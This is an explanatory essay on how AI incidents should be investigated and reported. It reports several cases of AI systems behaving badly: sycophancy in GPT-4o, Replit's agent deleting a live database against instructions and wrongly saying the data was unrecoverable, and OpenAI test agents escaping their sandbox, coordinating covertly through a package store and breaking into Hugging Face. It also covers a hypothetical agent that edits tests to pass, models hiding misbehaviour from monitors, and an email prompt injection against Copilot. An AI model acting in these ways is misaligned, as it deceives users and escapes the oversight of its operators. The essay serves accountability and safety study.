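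OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The results of its standard tests of maths, coding and conversation generally looked good, as did those of an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style.

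The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because training had pushed the model towards answers that users liked and the test measured whether users liked them. Philippe Jorion had similarly criticized LTCM for using the same table of risks to choose its positions and to check them.

In training, this was a dynamic failure, because the harm came from combining ratings that recorded what users approved of with training that made highly rated answers more common. The finished model broke a rule that OpenAI had written beforehand, since the Model Spec discourages sycophancy. But no line of code was faulty, and removing the user ratings would have thrown away a signal that OpenAI often found useful.

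The release was an ordinary decision by a deployer, in which OpenAI's staff chose good test results over the testers' unease. The company called this "the wrong call" and accepted responsibility for interpreting users' feedback correctly. It promised to block launches for bad behaviour even when the evidence is only qualitative, to test for sycophancy, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. It named no individual and published no test scores that would let outsiders check its account of the training.

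A similar cause led OpenAI's models to keep mentioning goblins and gremlins, starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported that OpenAI traced this to a reward signal that accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. A feedback loop in training then spread the metaphors to the other modes.

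OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also published measurements of how often goblins appeared in real use, which is better evidence than it gave for GPT-4o. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. By contrast, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o's previous version in about a day.

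### Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has blamed an employee for some of its chatbot's behaviour and old code for the rest. In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder attributed the change to an employee who had recently come from OpenAI. On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations on the social network X, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of its prompt. The Decoder (2025) pointed out how similar the two explanations were.

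xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved in the May change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its review of changes and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, as SpaceDaily reported. These remedies suggest a weak process as much as a disobedient employee. If one person could change the instructions of a widely used chatbot without approval in February, a second such change in May was not very surprising.

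In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk first said that it had been too compliant with users' prompts. A few days later, xAI instead blamed an update to the code that prepared Grok's input. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update restored a set of discarded instructions at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, and they stayed active for 16 hours. Knight Capital's loss also began when an update reactivated obsolete code.

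xAI supported this account with ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduced the three instructions that xAI held responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so a hateful post could draw a hateful reply.

Somebody at xAI had written those lines, and the company had recently published a similar one. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt. Readers can therefore inspect some of the instructions, which is unusual, but they can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the old lines and how much from the new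 line.

### Bugs, a default setting and a deleted database

In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Some suspected that the company was quietly giving them a weaker product to save money. Anthropic denied this, blaming "infrastructure bugs alone" and saying that it never reduced quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025).

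Anthropic described three overlapping defects, according to InfoQ (2025). The first sent requests to servers set up for a different length of text, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second was a server misconfiguration that corrupted some answers. The third was a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip, and it affected one model for almost two weeks. Each defect produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints did not seem to have a common cause.

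Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the drop in Claude's quality, gives dates that readers can compare with their own bad experiences. Anthropic also admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, and said it would continuously test quality on the systems that serve customers. The explanation is specific enough to be convincing, but only Anthropic has the records that could confirm it did not deliberately lower quality to save resources.

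Similar complaints returned in March 2026, this time mostly about Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, only one of which was a bug:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the tool seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results in return for much faster ones. It reversed the decision on 7 April and called it the wrong tradeoff.
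- On 26 March, it released code to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. The code cleared the reasoning at every later turn too, so Claude kept losing track of why it was doing things.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words or fewer. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one measure.

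Anthropic repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. In the first change, it deliberately gave up some quality for speed, though it had announced the change inside the product and users could switch it back. Anthropic gave unusually good evidence for the bug. It described how the code failed and reported that its newest model found the bug when given the full code, but the previous model did not.

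Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code and to test every change to the system prompt more widely. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) objected that users had waited seven weeks for an explanation and that many had assumed they were at fault.

In Replit's best-known incident, in July 2025, its AI coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, after he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then told him that he could not recover the data, but a backup existed, according to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*. The app was only a demonstration, though Lemkin said he had lost about 100 hours of work.

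A model's explanation of its own failure is poor evidence, as Lemkin discovered, but it can be partly right. In May, one of Grok's replies to a user had included the claim that its creators had instructed it to talk about white genocide, and xAI then confirmed that somebody had changed Grok's instructions.

Replit had used one database for previews, tests and the live app. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said on X that the company was separating development from live data and working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. The Stack put some of the blame on Lemkin for believing the agent instead of reading the manual. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, replied in effect that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups, so it could not direct anyone to them.

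Replit released little evidence about why the agent ignored its instructions, but separate databases protect a customer whatever the reason. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes a different way to restore each database. Similarly, the limit could have stopped Knight's router whatever had caused the fault.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious well-documented incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. Agents running those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data.

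The agents were supposed to work separately, but they used a shared store of software packages as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and 700 took part in the break-in, according to *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the behaviour partly to training. Over one training run, agents had increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing the test software, and training had reinforced this. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

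Many agents had already found the answer to their task by cheating, but they kept trying to break into Hugging Face because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

The other part of the explanation was missing safeguards. OpenAI ran these tests without the protections it gives customers. It later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, and found that these could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring the models' written reasoning, but was not running it on the tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

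OpenAI released far more evidence than it had for GPT-4o, including a technical report and extracts from the agents' reasoning. It also let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own report. METR acknowledged that the report did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone or how good OpenAI's investigation was.

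News coverage tended to blame the machine. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* collected early headlines, including one from ABC7 that said the technology had "acted on its own". Fortune's article on the August reports still had "rogue" in its title, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Singh (2026) objected in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that this word treats the agents' autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions it set up.

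Nguyen and colleagues supported the same objection with a timeline. On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent use the message board and gain forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After agents gained administrator access to the software store, OpenAI paused the tests, made partial repairs and resumed on 7 July, days before the break-in. On 29 July, 64 days after the first sighting, it found the last copy of a model still running. Nguyen and colleagues also noted that OpenAI had fired three researchers who raised alarms about its internal processes.

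Nguyen and colleagues are right that people could have prevented the break-in. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July were both causes under the but-for test. But Nguyen and colleagues go too far in treating the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards. Training had made cheating and secret communication more common, and agents copied one another's aims. A developer who fixed only the test environment would still have had models that look for a way out of the next one.

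OpenAI's remedies address both parts. It is training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model this capable is trained or tested with access to tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the training or test unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the test in June if somebody had classed the alert as severe.

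### Who must report what

No law required the companies to publish these accounts. The main reporting rules differ in how much information about causes they require.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Asks for the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, the provider must investigate |
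| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, then updates and a final report | Yes, a root-cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, to the state | 72 hours | No |

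The AI Act's reporting duty covers incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system in ways that could hide the cause. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for most of these systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products such as machinery to 2 August 2028.

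A separate duty to report incidents has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the code of practice sets out how to meet it. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Developers who did sign should report the chain of events, the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. Of the reports these rules call for, this one is the closest to an accident report, though the developer writes it.

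California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires incident reports to give the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A report that meets these requirements may not explain why the incident happened. The public learns less than officials do, because the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar information.

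The Hugging Face incident does not clearly fit any of these rules. Most of SB 53's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and the developer was not deliberately testing for such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute each condition. The EU code lists serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to report them, but the EU's duty applies to models that companies supply in Europe, and OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. The GPT-4o update and the faults at Anthropic would probably not have counted under any of these rules.

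Congress has not passed a general requirement to report AI incidents. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require independent verification of developers' safety work, and OpenAI has supported that part, according to Singh. For automated vehicles, however, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The reporting form mainly covers facts such as speed, weather and injuries, and the agency can then investigate the cause itself.

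### Incident databases

Public databases collect AI incidents whether or not a law covers them. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the best known, the AI Incident Database, which has been online since 2020. Its editors link news reports about each incident and record the "alleged" developer and deployer and the parties allegedly harmed. This wording is sensible because most entries rely on journalists who could not inspect the system.

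Separate fields for who built a system and who used it are useful when those are different organizations, as when a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, although neither field records which decision went wrong. They are much less informative about the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI belongs in both.

The database records causes through additional classification schemes. One, which Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor published in 2022, covers a system's goal, its technical method and the likely technical failure. Editors mark each failure as either known or potential, because public reports rarely contain enough detail to confirm it. Another scheme, from a research group at MIT, records whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. For the GPT-4o update, an editor could choose "AI", because the model flattered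 people, or "human", because staff released it despite the warnings. A count of such choices would partly measure how journalists describe incidents.

Hilda Hadan and colleagues analysed 202 AI incidents involving privacy and ethics in *Who Is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025). They found that many resulted from poor organisational decisions and breaches of the law, and that developers and users reported too few incidents. This supports the view that the causes are often human. But incidents become public partly because someone can be blamed, so the sample is less likely to include training failures that have no obvious culprit.

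### The resemblance to finance

Reporters often blame the machine at first when an AI incident occurs, as they did at Knight, and critics then blame the company. But developers sometimes attribute the incident to human decisions within days. OpenAI admitted it had made a bad decision about GPT-4o a week after the update, whereas the public waited more than a year for the SEC's findings about Knight. Blame passes between fewer organizations in AI because the same firm usually designs and deploys the system.

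The larger difference is that the finance cases produced competing accounts. JPMorgan and the Senate, for example, disagreed about why the bank adopted its new risk model. For GPT-4o, Grok and Claude, only the company's account draws on internal records. Each explanation also favoured the company that gave it. Blaming an unauthorised change made xAI look like the victim of its own employee, and blaming bugs cleared Anthropic of cheating its customers. Both explanations could be true, and Anthropic's is detailed enough to be credible, but a company that had made an embarrassing choice would also have reason to give explanations like these.

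METR and Redwood Research produced a second account of the Hugging Face incident, but they concentrated on the models' behaviour and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have also opened inquiries, and California's attorney general has issued a subpoena. Investigators with subpoena power could go further by asking for the messages in which OpenAI's staff decided on 27 June to let the test continue. But the attorneys general and the commission are mainly investigating whether laws were broken, so they could learn who made that decision and still have no reason to publish why it had seemed safe.

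## What should an AI incident review ask?

A review of an AI incident should establish what happened, and what would have happened under other conditions, before it asks who was at fault. People who start with fault tend to stop looking once they have found someone. The failures in finance and AI suggest taking five steps, in this order:

1. Fix the timeline, going back well before the harm. Knight Capital's engineers broke their program seven years before it lost any money.
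2. Ask whether each part met its specification, as its makers wrote it before the incident. This separates a defect from a dynamic failure.
3. Rerun the system with one factor changed at a time.
4. Look for the same behaviour in other models and at other firms. LTCM's managers could not have found the copied trades by studying their own fund.
5. Ask who could have prevented the harm, and what it would have cost them.

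Urgent repairs shouldn't wait for all this. A company can switch off a dangerous agent on the first day and still investigate properly.

### The evidence and who holds it

| Step | Evidence needed | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Logs of prompts, actions and tool results; release dates; staff messages | Developer, deployer and tool suppliers each hold part |
| Specification | Rules for the model, reward definitions, permissions, review procedures | Developer; deployer for permissions and reviews |
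| Reruns | Exact model version and settings, the files the agent worked on, copies saved during training | Developer; deployer for the files |
| Other models and firms | Other customers' logs, rivals' test results, earlier incident reports | Nobody holds all of it |
| Prevention | Results of earlier tests, warnings, reasons for approving the release | Developer and deployer |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains why a reviewer needs such records and sorts the causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors include training data, rewards, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools). Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent finds. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. These terms describe the agent's behaviour and don't assume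 that it thinks like a person.

Public information is rarely enough to tell these apart. In 2025, security researchers showed that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. As Ezell and colleagues point out, Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for its user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Only Microsoft had the logs that might show which happened.

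Logs can also disappear. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic deleted most business customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for a default period, and for longer if somebody opens an investigation or the agent does risky work such as handling money.

Technical logs don't show why somebody thought a release was safe, so Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, want companies to also preserve records of approvals, safeguards and assumptions about risk. They also cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A review that starts its timeline at the first automatic alert could miss earlier events.

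### An agent that alters its tests

Suppose a company that sells subscriptions uses a coding agent from another firm. On Thursday 12 March, an engineer asks the agent to add a loyalty discount and make all the tests pass. Three of the project's 214 tests then fail. Those three check that no customer gets two discounts at once. The agent changes the results they expect, and all 214 tests pass. The engineer's colleague approves the work. Over the weekend, 1,900 customers each get an extra $20 off, which costs the company $38,000.

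This incident and its figures are invented, but the behaviour is realistic. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping tests.

**The timeline.** The agent's log shows that the agent edited the tests at 2:40 p.m., one minute before they all passed. The developer's records start in January, when the developer trained the model by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded passing tests. In February the developer found that the model altered tests in 2 percent of trial tasks, below the developer's limit of 5 percent, and in March it released the model.

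The incident's end date is less clear. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting template asks for an end date without defining it. The end date could be the Monday when the company restored its old code, the day it finished correcting bills, or the day the developer replaced the model. A reviewer should record all three dates, because other customers were still at risk until the last one.

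A review should ask whether the model met its specification. In this case it did not, because it altered tests without permission, which the developer's published rules prohibited. The grader rewarded passing tests, as its designers intended. The scaffolding let the agent edit any file, as the manual stated, and the company got the one human approval it required. No code was faulty, and the training process worked as written, but it produced a model that broke the rules.

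Investigators restore the project's files to their state before the edit and rerun the agent 200 times under each of four conditions. They count how often it cheats, either by editing the tests or by writing code that recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected answers.

| Condition | Edited the tests | Wrote code to fool the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As on 12 March | 36 | 4 | 40 (20%) |
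| With an instruction not to edit tests | 10 | 14 | 24 (12%) |
| With the test files locked | 0 | 26 | 26 (13%) |
| With a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning | 2 | 0 | 2 (1%) |

Locking the files stops the agent from editing tests, but most of the cheating continues. The early copy hardly ever cheats, though it also leaves the three tests failing more often. Reinforcement learning is therefore a cause, but this comparison can't show whether the grader or some other part of the training was responsible. To find out, the developer would have to repeat some of the training with a different grader, which takes much more computing than running a finished model. The reruns also show that the model cheated on some tasks far more often than February's average of 2 percent.

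**Other models and firms.** The developer searches its other customers' logs and finds 60 more projects in which the agent altered tests, mostly without harm. Investigators give the discount task to models from four rival developers, and two of them sometimes cheat as well.

The AI Incident Database calls some of these cases variants. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) defines a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known one. This stops a database from counting one fault many times, but it excludes the rivals' models because they are different systems. A review should include them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed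 before.

The review should ask who could have prevented the incident. The colleague who approved the change could have noticed the edited tests. The company could have required separate approval for changes to tests. The developer, which had measured the problem a month before release, could have used a grader that was harder to fool. The developer's 5 percent limit deserves the closest scrutiny. If customers give the agent 100,000 tasks a week, even a 2 percent rate means 2,000 altered projects a week.

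### What each review would recommend

A review that stopped at the designer would have a good case. Somebody chose a grader that rewarded passing tests and did nothing to prevent the model from changing them. The obvious remedy is to penalise such edits in training. A review that went through all five steps would recommend more:

| | Review that stops at the designer | Review that continues |
|---|---|---|
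| Training | Penalise edits to tests | Also score the code on hidden tests that the agent can't see or change |
| Release | No change | Set limits by the number of failures expected in use, and test the hardest tasks separately |
| Customers | No change | Require separate approval for changes to tests |
| Other developers | No change | Send them the task and the results |

Penalising the agent for editing tests, the narrow remedy, might make matters worse. When investigators locked the test files, the agent wrote more code to fool the tests, and a penalty could have the same effect. Customers would find that code harder to notice than an edited test. A designer under pressure might also penalise the model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which this kind of penalty led models to hide their misbehaviour, and that would deprive the next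 investigator of useful evidence.

Ezell and colleagues describe an incident as a chain of causes leading to one agent's mistake. This description suits the first three steps better than the fourth, because rival developers are not part of that chain. Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), a method from safety engineering, models who and what controls the system, then looks for the controls that failed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends CAST for AI incidents and notes that investigators have applied it to the Boeing 737 MAX and the 2008 financial crisis. For the subscription company, a CAST diagram would show the people who set the 5 percent limit, whom a study of the agent's reasoning would miss.

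Reporting forms can lead a reviewer to a conclusion too early. The European Commission's template starts with what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for a later report. A form proposed by the OECD offers categories such as human error, misuse and overreliance on AI from the start. Such categories make incidents easier to count, but on the Monday after the faulty discount, an honest employee might well have chosen human error because a colleague had approved the change.

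### Proposals for an investigation board

The usual model for an independent AI investigator is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which finds the probable cause of an accident and recommends how to prevent another, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. In 2024, researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University policy institute, proposed a safety board for significant AI incidents.

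The Hugging Face break-in made the idea much more urgent, but its supporters disagreed about who should investigate. One coalition asked the Trump administration for an independent inquiry supported by outside auditors, according to Chris MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for a congressional investigation. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that by September some experts wanted a new federal agency. In November members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents, according to DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026).

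Congress can compel testimony, and the Senate's report on JPMorgan shows it can investigate carefully. But it chooses its subjects politically and doesn't keep a permanent staff of AI investigators. A regulator has the staff but may have approved the system or ignored a warning about it. *Beyond Training* (2026) makes the best argument for a standing board, which is that operators, regulators and investigators should be separate because operators otherwise tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

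The United States has tried something similar for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, published a severe report on Microsoft's security failures in 2024. The board had no power to compel evidence, and many of its members had other jobs in government or industry. The government dismissed all the members in January 2025. An AI board would need subpoena power, full-time investigators and a legal basis that makes it harder to abolish.

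Even a strong board can only recommend changes. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB made 74 findings and 50 safety recommendations, according to a 2026 NTSB statement. The NTSB complained that Congress left for its August 2026 recess without acting on a final bill. To avoid this problem, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, proposes requiring developers to plan repairs and having someone check that they make them.

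### Which incidents to report

A board can investigate only the incidents it hears about. Robusto (2025), in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, proposed a national hub for voluntary incident reports. GovAI wants reporting to be mandatory and to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for reporting.

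Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, are more cautious about copying aviation. They studied nine American industries and found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability. People report freely to an agency that can't punish them, but such an agency can't hold firms to account. They suggest that learning and accountability may need separate systems.

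They also doubt that AI companies would join a voluntary scheme like the one NASA runs for pilots. When American railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. AI developers compete intensely and already withhold technical details, and their staff have almost no unions, which help run some aviation programmes. This is a good reason to make companies report serious incidents, though voluntary reports from users and employees can still add information.

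Near misses are valuable because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a health care estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, in which a model the company was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them, so no serious harm followed, but any developer that gives agents practice websites could learn from the mistake.

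Too many reports could overwhelm the people who have to read them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offers a sensible compromise, which is to document more severe incidents in more detail. The 60 other projects with altered tests might need one line each, while the faulty discount might need a full report.

The rules also have to be precise. Some American states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite a study that found consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed the gap. An AI developer could similarly exploit a vague phrase such as "loss of control".

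The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. About a week later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

### Protection, access and publication

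GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy institute IAPS, combines similar protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes similar rules that the European Union already has for aviation. They make some reports compulsory, but also require authorities to remove names and not to punish honest mistakes.

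The protection should cover what people write or say for the review, but not the logs, emails and test results that already existed. The developer of the coding agent could then explain its 5 percent limit to investigators without that explanation appearing in a lawsuit. The subscription company could still obtain the February test results and argue that the limit was careless.

Protection encourages cooperation but can't guarantee it, so investigators also need a legal right to evidence. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that a company should not be able to block scrutiny just by calling material sensitive. According to the same work, the EU's scientific panel of independent experts can raise concerns about general-purpose models but can't compel access by itself. Investigators should have the right to rerun the model as well as see documents. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting them test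 the exact model on the developer's premises or through a secure connection.

Investigators should also publish what they learn. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate serious incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement for them to report the result. Investigators should release at least the timeline, the rerun results and the recommendations. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends avoiding narrative text in standard reports, because it can reveal private information. This makes sense for a database of thousands of incidents, but a list of categories could not show that the agent started fooling the tests once it could no longer edit them.

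### Objections to the procedure

Protecting reports could shield negligent firms. A separate liability process removes much of that risk, because victims can still sue and regulators can still fine a firm that ignored a known precaution. But not every failure will lead to a lawsuit. The subscription company lost $38,000, which might not cover the cost of suing. Most of the 60 other projects with altered tests came to no harm, so their owners have nothing to sue for. And if only the developer knows about a failure, nobody else can start a case. Regulators therefore need to see enough of the evidence to act on serious negligence, although this will make some firms less candid with investigators.

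Developers might also use "emergent behaviour" as an excuse. Such behaviour appears in training without anyone having programmed it, but the developer may still have been able to expect it. In the invented case, the excuse fails because of the February test. California's AB 316 already bars a similar excuse in court. Liability is less helpful when a behaviour is truly new and the developer took reasonable care. Strict liability could still compensate the victims, but it would not require the developer to find out what caused the behaviour.

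Trade secrets and security are a more serious difficulty. A full account of how an agent escaped its test environment could help somebody repeat the escape, and reward definitions are commercially valuable. Investigators can see this material in confidence and either publish it after developers have fixed the problem or leave out the dangerous details. Outsiders then have to trust a small group, and Ezell and colleagues warn that such a group may lack the technical expertise to analyse the incident. Lawsuits do little to solve this, because courts can seal sensitive documents and companies often settle on confidential terms.

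It isn't always clear who has the evidence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a company running one agent can't see what happens when that agent passes malicious instructions to another company's agent. With open models, which people can download and run themselves, the developer may have no logs. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent reporting for such models, but a board can't subpoena records if nobody kept them.

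Reruns may also fail to reproduce the event. Models' answers vary at random, websites change, and a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Randomness is the easiest of these problems to handle. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance that it occurs in none of *n* independent reruns is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 10 reruns miss it | Chance that 200 reruns miss it |
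|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 11% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 50 | 82% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 98% |

Two hundred reruns are enough for the agent that altered its tests, but they would be very unlikely to reproduce a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. A popular agent could still show such a behaviour every day. For behaviour this rare, investigators have to rely on the original logs and search other customers' records for similar cases. Failure to reproduce the behaviour should not clear the developer. A court would not need a successful rerun either, since a civil claimant usually has to prove only that a cause was more likely than not.

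Incidents that involve many agents are even harder to reproduce. To rerun the Hugging Face break-in faithfully, OpenAI would have to recreate about 1,200 agents and the messages they exchanged. When the agents belong to different companies, no single developer could recreate the incident, and a court might find that none of the companies had been careless. A board with access to all the companies could at least compare their logs and recommend a change to the rules they share.
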